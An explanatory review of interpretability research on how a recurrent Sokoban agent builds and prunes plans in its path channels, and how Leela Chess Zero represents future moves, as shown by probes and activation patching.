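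Bush and colleagues also changed levels in ways that never happen in training. If the network has a general procedure for connecting boxes to targets, it should still form routes in these levels. When they removed the agent from the board, the network still connected boxes to targets, although in some levels it later lost the whole plan for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. It also formed routes in levels with five or six boxes.

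When researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through an episode, the network found a new route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in three of five examples and kept the longer route in the other two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them. A search that kept comparing alternatives should have found the shorter route, so the two failures are more consistent with a procedure that repairs broken routes than with one that always looks for the best route.

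### The plan while the agent paces

If the agent paces because its plan isn't ready, the plan should be worse at the start of a cycle than at the same point in other levels, and it should improve faster during the cycle. Most cycles come early in a level, when any plan is likely to be poor, so Taufeeque and colleagues paired each step in a cycle with the same-numbered step from a random episode in which the agent wasn't in a cycle at that step.

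| Measure from the box probe | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start of a cycle or at the matched step, hard levels | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Change in F1 per step, hard levels | +0.96 | +0.60 |
| Growth of the plan per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |
| Change in F1 per step, medium levels | +1.40 | +0.84 |

The 17-point difference at the start is strong evidence that most cycles aren't random navigation errors, which should be about as common when the plan is good as when it is bad. But matching by time step doesn't account for differences between levels, so the agent may pace on levels where box moves are harder to predict throughout. Even then, pacing would be related to the level's difficulty for the network, which the cycle counts alone hadn't shown.

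The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a plan that starts out worse has more room to improve. On hard levels, the average plan at the start of a cycle is 48.9 points short of a perfect F1 score and gains 0.96 points per step, or 2.0% of the shortfall. The matched plan is 31.9 points short and gains 0.60 points per step, or 1.9%. By this rough calculation, the network improves its plan at nearly the same relative rate whether or not the agent is pacing.

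That is consistent with the explanation of pacing. The network makes three ticks per step either way, so there is no reason to expect a loop to speed up its planning. The loop only has to keep the agent from pushing a box while the plan improves. But the higher rate then adds little to the evidence from the lower starting score. A better comparison would match steps by both time and F1 score.

The difference in plan growth has a similar problem. When the agent pushes a box, it carries out part of its plan, and the arrow on the square that the box left usually disappears. This can't happen during a cycle, because the agent isn't moving boxes. Pushes could explain the whole difference of 0.66 squares per step only if the agent pushed a box on about two out of three of the matched steps. It probably pushes less often than that at the start of a level, when it mostly walks, but pushes could still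 explain part of the difference.

On average, F1 improves more during cycles, but the two distributions overlap, so many cycle steps improve the plan no more than ordinary steps do. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that some cycles are accidental. The overlap can't show how many, because a useful loop may include several steps with little improvement and one with a lot. The total change in F1 over each loop would be more informative.

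The gains are also so small that the agent probably does not usually pace until its plan is finished. At the average rate on hard levels, a four-step loop raises the F1 score by less than four points, much less than the 17-point difference at the start. Either a few loops produce most of the benefit, or the agent often starts pushing boxes while its plan is still poor. The second possibility would fit with the agent not pacing enough on levels it can solve only with forced thinking steps.

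### The plan and the thinking-time gain in early training

If the agent uses these plans to benefit from extra time, the benefit shouldn't appear in training before the plans do. Bush and colleagues checked this using copies of their agent saved every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy, because the correct labels depend on how that copy plays. They then gave each copy 1,000 medium levels and counted the ones it failed without extra time but solved with five thinking steps.

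Copies with higher macro F1 scores also solved more additional levels, and this was true for the probes on all three layers. Bush and colleagues then compared the additional levels with the rise in F1 between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking time. This is a more direct test because it measures how much the plan improves during the delay, not just whether the network represents one. Copies whose plans improved more also tended to solve more additional levels.

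The result could have ruled out the planning explanation if the agent had benefited from extra time long before anyone could decode a plan, because something else would have had to cause the benefit. But the correlation doesn't show that better plans caused the gain. Many abilities improve early in training, and any two that do will be correlated across copies of the same network. The gain might correlate just as well with how accurately the network recognizes a box stuck in a corner. The 50 copies also come from one training run, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 separately trained networks.

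A further problem with the F1 score is that it depends on the agent's behavior. Early in training, an agent moves almost at random, so no probe could predict its moves far ahead. As its play becomes more regular, the probes can become more accurate even if the network's representation of the future hasn't improved. Training matching probes on the raw board for every copy of the network would show how much of the rise in F1 comes from more predictable play.

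Counting only the levels that the agent solves with extra thinking time but fails without it also overstates the gain. The extra steps make the agent fail some levels it would otherwise solve, and an agent whose play changed haphazardly after a delay would solve some new levels by luck. The net change in the number of solved levels would be a fairer measure.

The two quantities don't always rise together later in training. The plan representations of Bush and colleagues' agent continued to improve after 50 million steps, when their F1 scores were still somewhat lower than at the end. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for two billion steps, the gain from extra thinking time on medium levels rose early and then slowly shrank. We would expect this if training also teaches a network to form a good plan in its first few ticks, leaving less to fix during the extra time.

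To show causation, researchers would have to change the plan without changing anything else in the network, so they needed levels where they knew which part of the plan was missing.

### A route that reaches the corridor entrance too late

Guez and colleagues had expected extra thinking time to be especially important when wrong decisions can't be undone. In the corridor levels described earlier, the only such decision is whether to push the near box onto its target, which blocks the way to the far box.

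If the network builds a route backward from the far box, it should take longer to discover the problem when the corridor is longer. The agent did need more thinking steps in longer corridors, from none with 2 squares to three with 14. (For the second-shortest corridor, Bush and colleagues' description of the levels gives 6 squares, while one sentence in their results has 4.)

Going from 2 squares to 14 takes three more thinking steps, or nine ticks, which suggests that the route grows by a square or two per tick ($12/9 \approx 1.3$). This estimate is rough because the experiment measured time in whole steps and used a threshold of half the levels. In their later slides, Taufeeque and colleagues describe weights that extend a plan one direction at a time and add turns near walls, which would help explain why longer routes need more ticks.

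Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's planned path at the end of each thinking step in levels with 14-square corridors. The sketch below shows the same process in a shorter corridor. Each letter shows the direction in which the agent plans to enter that square, and a dash means no arrow is shown.

```
Level          Early          Later          Finally
##########     ##########     ##########     ##########
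#   ######     #---######     #---######     #---######
#   ######     #---######     #---######     #---######
# @$.  $.#     #--R---R-#     #--R-RRR-#     #--URRRR-#
#   ######     #---######     #---######     #-DR######
##########     ##########     ##########     ##########
```

In the early plan, the agent moves right, pushing the near box onto the target. Meanwhile, a separate piece of the route appears at the far box and grows backward along the corridor. Once that piece reaches the entrance, the start of the plan changes so that the agent goes down, right and up, which pushes the near box out of the way, and then walks into the corridor. The sketch leaves out the later moves that bring the near box back to its target.

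In all five published examples, the plan still contained the bad push after the third tick, when the agent would have moved if the researchers hadn't held it still. Without thinking steps, the agent made that push and failed. After five thinking steps, the path had reached the entrance, the plan had changed, and the agent solved all five levels.

The decoded plan shows which mistake the agent is about to make, what information is missing, and when that information arrives, which is much more specific than a rise in average F1. A general warm-up of the memory is an unlikely explanation, because the bad push disappears from the plan only when the route from the far box reaches the entrance.

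The network could still be spreading a simple warning along the corridor, as suggested earlier, instead of planning a path. The arrows might look the same either way, because the agent can enter each corridor square from only one side on its way to the far box. To find out whether the arrow at the entrance changes the agent's decision, Bush and colleagues had to put it there themselves.

### Replacing the extra time with one planned move

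They did this in the Cutoff levels from the previous section, which have the same structure as the corridor levels. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps, but it solved the great majority when given enough steps.

If the agent fails because its planned route hasn't reached the entrance in time, adding the missing arrow should have the same effect as extra thinking time. That arrow is the `R` at the corridor entrance in the sketch above, which appears only in the final plan. Bush and colleagues gave the agent no thinking steps and added this arrow to its memory at every tick until it moved the near box. They counted a run as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level.

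The agent solved levels it otherwise always failed when the arrow was added at the second layer. The researchers supplied one later step of the plan, and the network computed the earlier push that this step required.

The Cutoff experiment provides the strongest evidence linking the thinking-time gain to the network's plan. The other measurements show that extra time improves both the plan and the agent's play, but extra time also gives the network more ticks for everything else it computes, so some other computation could be improving play while the plan improves alongside it. In the Cutoff levels, Bush and colleagues added part of the plan without adding time, and the agent avoided the same mistake it avoids after thinking steps. The corridor snapshots had already shown that this part of the plan appears during thinking time, just before the decision changes.

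The experiment shows that the added arrow can replace the extra time, but not that thinking steps always work by producing the arrow. To test that, researchers could give the agent five thinking steps while removing the arrow from the entrance at every tick. If the agent then blocked the corridor, the arrow would be necessary for the benefit of extra time. If it still avoided the push, the network would have another way to detect the problem.

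Ordinary levels are also more complicated, because each has four boxes and the agent may fail because of a bad order, a wrong target or an unfinished route. The box timings from medium levels do suggest a similar mistake. On levels that the agent solves only with extra time, it places its first boxes too soon when it doesn't have that time. Researchers could test these levels by copying the decoded box routes from the end of thinking time into the memory at the start, then letting the agent move without delay. The share of these levels that the agent then solved would show how much of the benefit of thinking time on ordinary levels comes from the plan.

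## The planning algorithm in the Sokoban network's weights

The decoded arrows show which route the network represents after each tick, but not how the network updates them from one tick to the next. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for that mechanism in the weights of the DRC(3,3) from the pacing experiments. They published a revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Because the network uses the same weights in every level, a mechanism found in them should operate in every level, whereas a decoded plan applies to only one. They call their account partial, though it covers most of the steps between the picture of the level and the agent's next move.

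### Channels that carry the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers by hand and labeled them by what makes them active.

| Group | Channels | What activity on a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will move off it in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move off it in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of future moves in two or more directions |
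| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabeled | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 *path channels*. A box-right channel, for example, is strongly active on every square from which a box will move right. A row of active squares represents a planned push to the right, and the path turns where the row meets a square that is active in a box-down channel. Bush and colleagues had guessed almost exactly this format when they designed their probes.

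Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, so the network has separate short-term and long-term channels. The short-term ones predict moves over the next ten steps, and the long-term ones predict moves up to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box will cross a square moving right and another will later cross it moving down. The down move stays in a long-term channel while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. After the first box crosses, the suppression ends and the down move enters the short-term "down" channel.

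### Starting and extending a path

Because the encoder has no nonlinear steps, the researchers could merge its weights with those of the layer it feeds into a single 9 by 9 window of weights from the picture to each gate. In the first layer, the windows for box-movement channels detect boxes and targets a few squares away. The box-right channel activates on squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. The network therefore starts with short pieces of path at both the box and the target.

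The pieces grow through *plan extension kernels*. A kernel is the 3 by 3 window of weights that connects one channel to another. If a box-right channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it on the next square to the left. Leaving out the gates, the new activation of a box-right channel on square $x$ of a row is roughly

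$$r'_x \approx w_f\, r_{x-1} + w_b\, r_{x+1} + t_x - b_x,$$

where $w_f$ and $w_b$ are the forward and backward weights. The term $t_x$ comes from *turn kernels*, which let a path in one direction start a path in another. Turn kernels have smaller weights than straight ones, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.

The term $b_x$ stops activity from spreading past the end of a path. It carries negative input from the encoder and the entity channels to walls, targets and squares next to boxes, which cancels the activity there.

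Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a *transition model*, the part of a planning program that specifies which situations can follow a given one. The kernels encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, where the next push has to begin. They apply this rule to each box separately, whereas an ordinary planning program would update the whole board after every push.

### Dead ends

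The extension kernels also remove bad paths. If a path reaches a wall, the activation there becomes negative. In the equation above, a negative $r_{x+1}$ lowers $r'_x$, which lowers the activation at the square before it on the next pass, so the negative value travels back along the path.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20 by 20 level with one box. A path growing backward from the target reaches a junction, where it can go straight or turn. The kernels that extend a path straight ahead are stronger, so it goes straight, turns at a wall and then runs into a second wall. Negative activation spreads back from this dead end and weakens the straight branch at the junction, and the other branch replaces it. The dead end appears in the activations at step 5, and the correct path at step 9.

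To test this explanation, the researchers flipped the sign of the negative activation at the dead end. The network then never backtracked, and its plan went straight through the wall.

### Two equal routes, tick by tick

The network also has to choose when two routes both work. On each square, the short-term box channels for different directions strengthen themselves and inhibit one another, an arrangement known as *winner-takes-all*. If each direction supports itself with weight $s$ and inhibits the others with weight $c$, two directions with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ receive inputs that differ by

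$$(s a_1 - c a_2) - (s a_2 - c a_1) = (s + c)(a_1 - a_2).$$

Inhibition therefore makes the difference between them larger than self-support alone would, and a small lead can grow over several ticks until one clearly wins. The long-term channels don't take part, so conflicting with an earlier plan doesn't erase a plan for later.

In the paper's main example, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The sketch below has the same structure. An asterisk marks the square where both directions are active.

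```
Level       Early       Growing     Settled
#######     #######     #######     #######
#@    #     #-----#     #-----#     #-----#
# $   #     #-*R--#     #-*RRD#     #-D---#
#     #     #-D--D#     #-D--D#     #-D---#
#    .#     #---R-#     #-RRR-#     #-RRR-#
#     #     #-----#     #-----#     #-----#
#######     #######     #######     #######
```

By the second tick, the encoder has started both routes from both ends, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen these pieces and the turn kernels add the corners. "Down" wins on the box's square at the sixth tick, the last of the second time step. Once the losing route has lost its first square, the rest of it fades. Paths keep growing until the eighth tick, so the last two stages in the sketch overlap in the real network.

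"Down" wins because the weights that connect the box-down channels to themselves happen to be slightly larger than those for box-right, not because anything about the level favors it. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, neither route suppressed the other and both stayed active.

### From the plan to the next move

To push a box down, the agent has to stand one square above it. An agent-down channel therefore copies a box-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in the agent's path to the box. Four channels then pick out the planned direction on the agent's square, and another four spread it across the board for the output head to read.

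After the agent moves, the encoder detects its new position and sends input that cancels the completed step in the plan. The plan gets shorter as the agent carries it out, and the network doesn't need to rebuild the rest.

### Evidence for the account

If the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, erasing what they store should make the agent play much worse. In the ablation mentioned earlier, erasing 37 of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 41.3%, against 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. Erasing all 59 cut it by 57.6%. Taufeeque and colleagues erased a channel by replacing its activations with what the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory, rather than by setting them to zero.

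They also changed the box-movement channels directly to make the agent take a different action, which worked in 86.3% of cases. This is only slightly higher than the 82.5% for their box probe, and both are best-case scores. Changing the next-action channels worked in about 99% of cases, which is unsurprising because the output head reads the move from them.

The labels fit some channels much better than others. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the present board and the agent's later moves. The average correlation was 66% for the box-movement channels, compared with 21% from the present board alone. For the combined path channels it was 48%, not much above the 40% for the channels they couldn't label. About half of the path channels are combined, so the account is less exact than the total of 59 suggests. The unlabeled channels also seem to contain some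 information about later moves.

The kernels are also messier than the description suggests. The clean forward and backward patterns appear in averages over many kernels, and most of the individual kernels shown for box-down channels don't have the ideal pattern. An average can reveal the main combined effect of many noisy kernels, but it can also hide kernels that do something else. This is why the tests at the dead end and on the two equal routes matter. Each changed one part of the mechanism and produced the predicted failure.

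Four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, also had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions. Most showed the winner-takes-all pattern too. The researchers found these channels with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with their labels for the original network (an F1 score of 73.7 out of 100). But Bush and colleagues had also seen routes grow from both ends in their own agent, so the mechanism probably isn't specific to one training run.

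The winner-takes-all pattern appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it by

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|},$$

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. The score went from about −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. They describe this as a rapid transition, but the score equals +1 whenever the first weight is positive and the second negative, however small both are. The weights themselves continued to grow long afterward. The timing still fits the behavior, since the gain from thinking time was strong by 70 million steps.

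### Why distant consequences need more ticks

An extension kernel reaches only the neighboring square, and the network runs three layers per tick, so these kernels can lengthen one end of a path by at most three squares per tick. Results on the corridor levels suggested that paths in Bush and colleagues' agent grow by one or two squares per tick, which is within this limit. A problem at the far end of a corridor can't affect the first push until a path has grown from there to the entrance.

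Dead ends take even longer, because the path has to reach the obstacle and the negative activation has to travel back. In the 20 by 20 level, the network needed four time steps to switch from the dead end to the correct path. If the agent pushes a box during those steps, it follows a path that the network is about to abandon, and thinking steps and pacing both delay that push.

The mechanism also suggests why the gain levels off after about six thinking steps. On an 8 by 8 playing area, most paths will have met or died out within 18 ticks. If the activations have settled by then, further ticks change little, even when the plan is wrong.

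The agent's indecision is also consistent with this algorithm. In the example with two equal routes, the network settled on the box's first direction only at the end of the second time step, after the agent had already moved once. A similar delay in the agent-movement channels could explain why the agent in the pacing experiments went right, came back and then went left, although Taufeeque and colleagues didn't trace the weights at that level.

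### Larger boards

Convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but the DRC's output head accepts only a 10 by 10 grid. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the head with simple probes that read the next move from each square of the last layer and combine the results. The replacement has 135 weights, compared with about 800,000 in the original, and chose the same move as the original about 78% of the time on medium levels.

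With this replacement, the network solved 221 of 486 human-designed levels that fit in the original grid, or 45%. It solved 19% of levels too large in one dimension and 13% of levels too large in both. Larger puzzles also tend to be harder in other ways, and the replacement head makes mistakes of its own, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

The zigzag levels isolate the effect of size better because they only require pushing boxes along a winding route. On levels 16 by 16 and larger, the network failed no matter how many thinking steps it had. Extra steps should have helped if it only needed more time to extend its path.

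Taufeeque and colleagues later found that the paths fade as they grow, and that on a very large board they don't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. As a simplified example, suppose each extension keeps 80% of the previous square's activation. After 15 squares, $0.8^{15} \approx 4\%$ is left, and giving the network more time doesn't restore the rest. If every weight were 1.2 times as large, each extension would keep 96%, and $0.96^{15} \approx 54\%$ would be left.

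The researchers made this change in the real network, multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 without any retraining. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end, which it had previously managed at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. (The main text of the conference version gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40 by 40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

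With larger factors, the network's activations became chaotic, and it could no longer back out of wrong paths. This may be because activity grew along every path, good or bad. In the illustration above, a factor of 1.4 would make each extension keep 112% of the activity.

The researchers used the account to diagnose and repair a failure, which is strong evidence for it. But the repair strengthened all the kernels that update the hidden state, and strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well. This suggests that fading paths were not the whole problem.

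### What the behavior had not revealed

The behavioral tests did not reveal that the network builds its routes from both ends, because an agent that extended paths only from the boxes would also benefit from extra time, pace before hard levels and need more ticks for longer corridors. Building from both ends roughly halves the time needed to build a long route, because the two halves grow at once. Bush and colleagues suggest that this efficiency may explain why the DRC matched or beat networks designed to plan only forward.

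The agent prefers short routes because the network picks whichever path connects to the target first, and a shorter path usually connects sooner. Although training takes away 0.1 points per step, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations in the path channels don't reflect a route's length.

An agent that compares penalties and an agent that follows the first path to connect will usually make the same moves. They should differ when a shorter route takes longer to build. For example, turn kernels are weaker than straight ones, so the second agent might take a slightly longer route with few corners over a short one with many. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan the network chooses, regardless of which plan is best.

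The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how the network decides when to switch boxes.

### Whether the network searches

Bush and colleagues concluded from the routes they decoded that the agent uses something like a *parallelized bidirectional search*. Such a search extends many paths at once, some forward from the start and others backward from the goal, until a forward path meets a backward one.

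In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had instead concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not perform explicit search. This was because they had found no simultaneous plans, no stored value for each plan and no clear link between thinking steps and the work done by A*.

To look for stored values, the researchers trained probes to predict the network's own estimate of the remaining reward. Probes that read a layer's activations across the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate. Probes that read one square at a time explained between 41% and 79%, and the researchers found no sign that these probes read the values of different plans. Averaging each channel over the board before probing lost almost nothing. An average can't show which route has which value, so the successful probes were probably just counting the squares the agent would visit, which nearly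 determines the remaining reward.

The comparison with A* was also weak evidence against search. A* examines whole-board positions one at a time, so its work grows with the number of promising positions. A network that extends every path at once can consider more alternatives in the same number of ticks, but it still needs more ticks for longer paths. Its thinking time should therefore correlate better with the length of the solution than with the number of positions A* examines, and it did.

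The 2025 analysis removes most of the reasons for the earlier denial. In the example with two equal routes, the network represents both at once and then selects one. In the dead-end example, a wall several squares away weakens one branch until another replaces it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore argue that the activations in the path channels work like a *value function*, the part of a search program that scores plans. The 2024 value probes would probably have missed this because they tested for reward estimates rather than path strength.

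How much this strength resembles a value is debatable. It rises when a path is supported from both ends and falls when the path meets an obstacle, so it carries information about consequences. But it doesn't include the penalty for each step, and a fixed difference in the weights determined the choice between the two equal routes. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues say they can identify "sort of a value function", and the paper's revised title mentions neither search nor a value function.

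The network seems to search, as Taufeeque and colleagues defined it in 2024, when it chooses a route for one box. It generates partial routes, weakens those that fail and follows the strongest. This also meets, in a limited form, Bush and colleagues' condition that a planning agent must evaluate its plans. Nobody has shown that the network compares complete solutions, such as two different orders for moving all four boxes.

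The answer matters to Taufeeque and colleagues partly because of the concept of a *mesa-optimizer*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself pursues a goal by optimizing, for instance by searching for plans that achieve it. Training is also a form of optimization, and the goal the system learns may differ from the one it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues called the DRC a mesa-optimizer in a forum post from July 2024, but added that it might not behave as a utility maximizer, an agent that always chooses whatever scores highest on a single measure. In 2025, they gave more evidence for the term, citing the planning process and path values that differ from the training reward. They consider that difference harmless because the penalty missing from the path values hardly changes which routes the agent takes.

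Very simple systems can also count as learned optimizers. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about the 2023 project that led to the Sokoban research, describes a network that marks dead ends as negative and spreads the marks back to each junction until only the correct path is left. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but says its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems. The DRC prunes paths in a similar way, but it also has competition between routes and can plan for several boxes. Its goals are still limited to getting boxes onto targets.

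## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Unlike the researchers who probed AlphaZero, Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in the activations of Leela's policy network. They also changed these activations to test whether the network uses future moves to choose its current move.

### A place in the network for every square

A transformer processes a sequence of positions, each of which holds a word or part of a word in a language model. Leela's transformer has 64 positions, one for each square of the chessboard, and keeps 768 numbers for each. As with the DRC's memory in Sokoban, this layout gave researchers an obvious place to look for information about a particular square.

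*Attention heads* move information between squares. A head gives each square 64 weights, which set how much information that square takes from each square on the board. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for a position, and Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes every square separately.

The policy output scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the *target square*). If information about another square matters to the move, attention must first move it to one of those two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores later moves on the squares they involve.

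### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues didn't expect look-ahead in every position, so they used behavior to choose which positions to search for it. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a principal variation, the best line for both sides. They counted each side's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

They then ran the puzzles through a small convolutional network with 390,000 weights (Leela has 109 million). They dropped a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves, or if Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues, describe the same filter with thresholds of 5% and 70% for the small network. About 22,500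 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

The idea is that a small network can learn simple heuristics, so the puzzles it fails are more likely to need look-ahead. But Leela might solve them with heuristics the small network didn't learn, so the filter only suggests which puzzles might involve look-ahead.

The filter also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there.

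The paper's main example is one of these. White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The same three moves work in this simplified position, where capital letters are White's pieces:

```
8  . . . . . . r k
7  . . . . . . p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . R . N . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . K .
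   a b c d e f g h
```

The knight moves to g6 with check, and Black's only legal reply is to capture it with the pawn from h7. That opens the h-file in front of the king, and the rook moves to h4 and gives mate. A network that looks ahead should have information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, even though neither the knight move nor Black's reply involves that square.

### Swapping the activations at one square

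Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each position, they generated a few hundred altered copies by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept the copies that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but barely changed the small network's output, then used the one that changed that output least. In the sketch, adding a black pawn on h6 would be such an alteration, because the pawn would stand between the rook and the king.

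They then swapped in the altered copy's activations, one square in one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the winning move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

In the early layers, the altered square had the largest effect because the two boards differ there. In the last layers, the first move's target square (g6 in the example) had the largest effect because the output takes the move's score from that square. In the middle layers, the third move's target square (h4) became important. Swapping its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues averaged the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, which came to 0.55.

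If the winning move starts with a probability of 50%, its odds are 1. A log-odds drop of 1.88 multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.15$, which leaves a probability of $0.15/1.15 \approx 13\%$. A drop of 0.55 leaves about 37%.

The comparison is strict because it sets one square chosen in advance against the best of 61 others. But it doesn't show what the network stores at h4. The information could be a fact about the present board, such as "a rook could reach this square".

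### From the third move back to the first

If information about h4 affects the choice of the knight move, some part of the network has to carry that information to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights brought information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

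Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so this is a very precise intervention. In most puzzles the drop was smaller, so the network either has other routes for the same information or depends on it less.

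Jenner and colleagues found attention heads in Leela that follow the way a particular piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could compute what a rook there would attack. To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the moving piece, except to the square the piece would come from.

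In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The result is hard to explain if h4 only stores that a rook can get there. The network apparently uses what the rook would do from h4 while the rook is still on d4. For this test, Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that it had consequences left to analyze.

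They also trained a probe to name the third move's target square. It has the same form as the calculation inside L12H12. For each square $y$, it computes

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y) \cdot (V h_{t_1}),$$

where $h_y$ is the activations at $y$, $h_{t_1}$ is the activations at the first move's target square, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The square with the highest score is the prediction. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

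The 92% figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves and where the opponent's reply is nearly forced, so it would surely be lower in ordinary positions. The random network is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a trained network that represented attacks and threats, but no line of play, would probably also make the third move easier to guess. The probe is convincing mainly because the interventions had already shown that the network uses information stored at that square.

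Together, these results meet the definition of look-ahead. They are weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square. In those puzzles, cutting the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than cutting the other 4,095, so this head's role may be largely specific to sacrifices. Patching the opponent's reply square had no comparable effect, possibly because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

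Jenner and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose unusually complex positions, didn't work out the algorithm, and didn't test for search, since they examined only one line of play per puzzle. Their account is therefore much less complete than the one for the Sokoban network.

### Longer lines

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. He labeled each puzzle by numbering its target squares in order of first use. The example above is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ.

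L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, and no single head stood out in 123 others. L12H12 also had a larger role in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in those that don't. Leela therefore seems to have several mechanisms for different kinds of position, and Jenner and colleagues' average over all puzzles hid this.

The importance of the fifth move varied in a similar way. Patching its target square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures on the third move's square and the player then moves elsewhere. The effect was weak in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found the same ordering for the third move and, less clearly, for the seventh. This suggests that the network uses a similar mechanism to look ahead different distances instead of a separate one for each.

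The evidence for the seventh move is thin. Cruz had only about 2,200 puzzles of that length, even after allowing the weaker network to give the first move a probability of up to 20%. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. He concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The results suggest that Leela has some information about the seventh move, but they are too weak to show that it calculates seven moves deep.

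The probes also decoded the opponent's moves, although patching the squares involved in those moves had little direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square doesn't disturb, or it may hardly use it.

### Two lines at once

To find out whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability. Both moves also needed a nearly forced continuation, and the player's moves across the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles qualified, and the four groups for which he shows patching results contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

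When two lines began with different moves, patching the third-move square of either line often raised the odds of the other's first move. L12H12 appeared to carry information back along each line separately.

This is good evidence that the network represents two lines, though the samples are small. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Damaging one line therefore automatically raises the probability of the other. If A has 50%, B has 40% and all other moves share 10%, halving B's weight raises A to $50/80 = 62.5\%$ without changing A's weight. The network could score each line independently and choose between them only at the last step. That would still be a simple form of search under the definition used for Sokoban.

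*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* supports the idea that BT4, a newer Leela network, scores moves separately. The researchers approximated every layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and found the 100 features that most affected each of the two leading moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by under 2% when the network strongly favored one move. Some of this separation comes from the design of the output, which reads different moves from different squares. The researchers also found an example of look-ahead like the one Jenner and colleagues reported.

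Cruz acknowledges that he can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A pattern that includes a sacrifice, a forced capture and a rook's path to the open column would produce many of the same results. The dispute is then partly about definitions, because a network that matches a pattern containing later moves, and uses those moves to choose the current one, is already doing a form of look-ahead.

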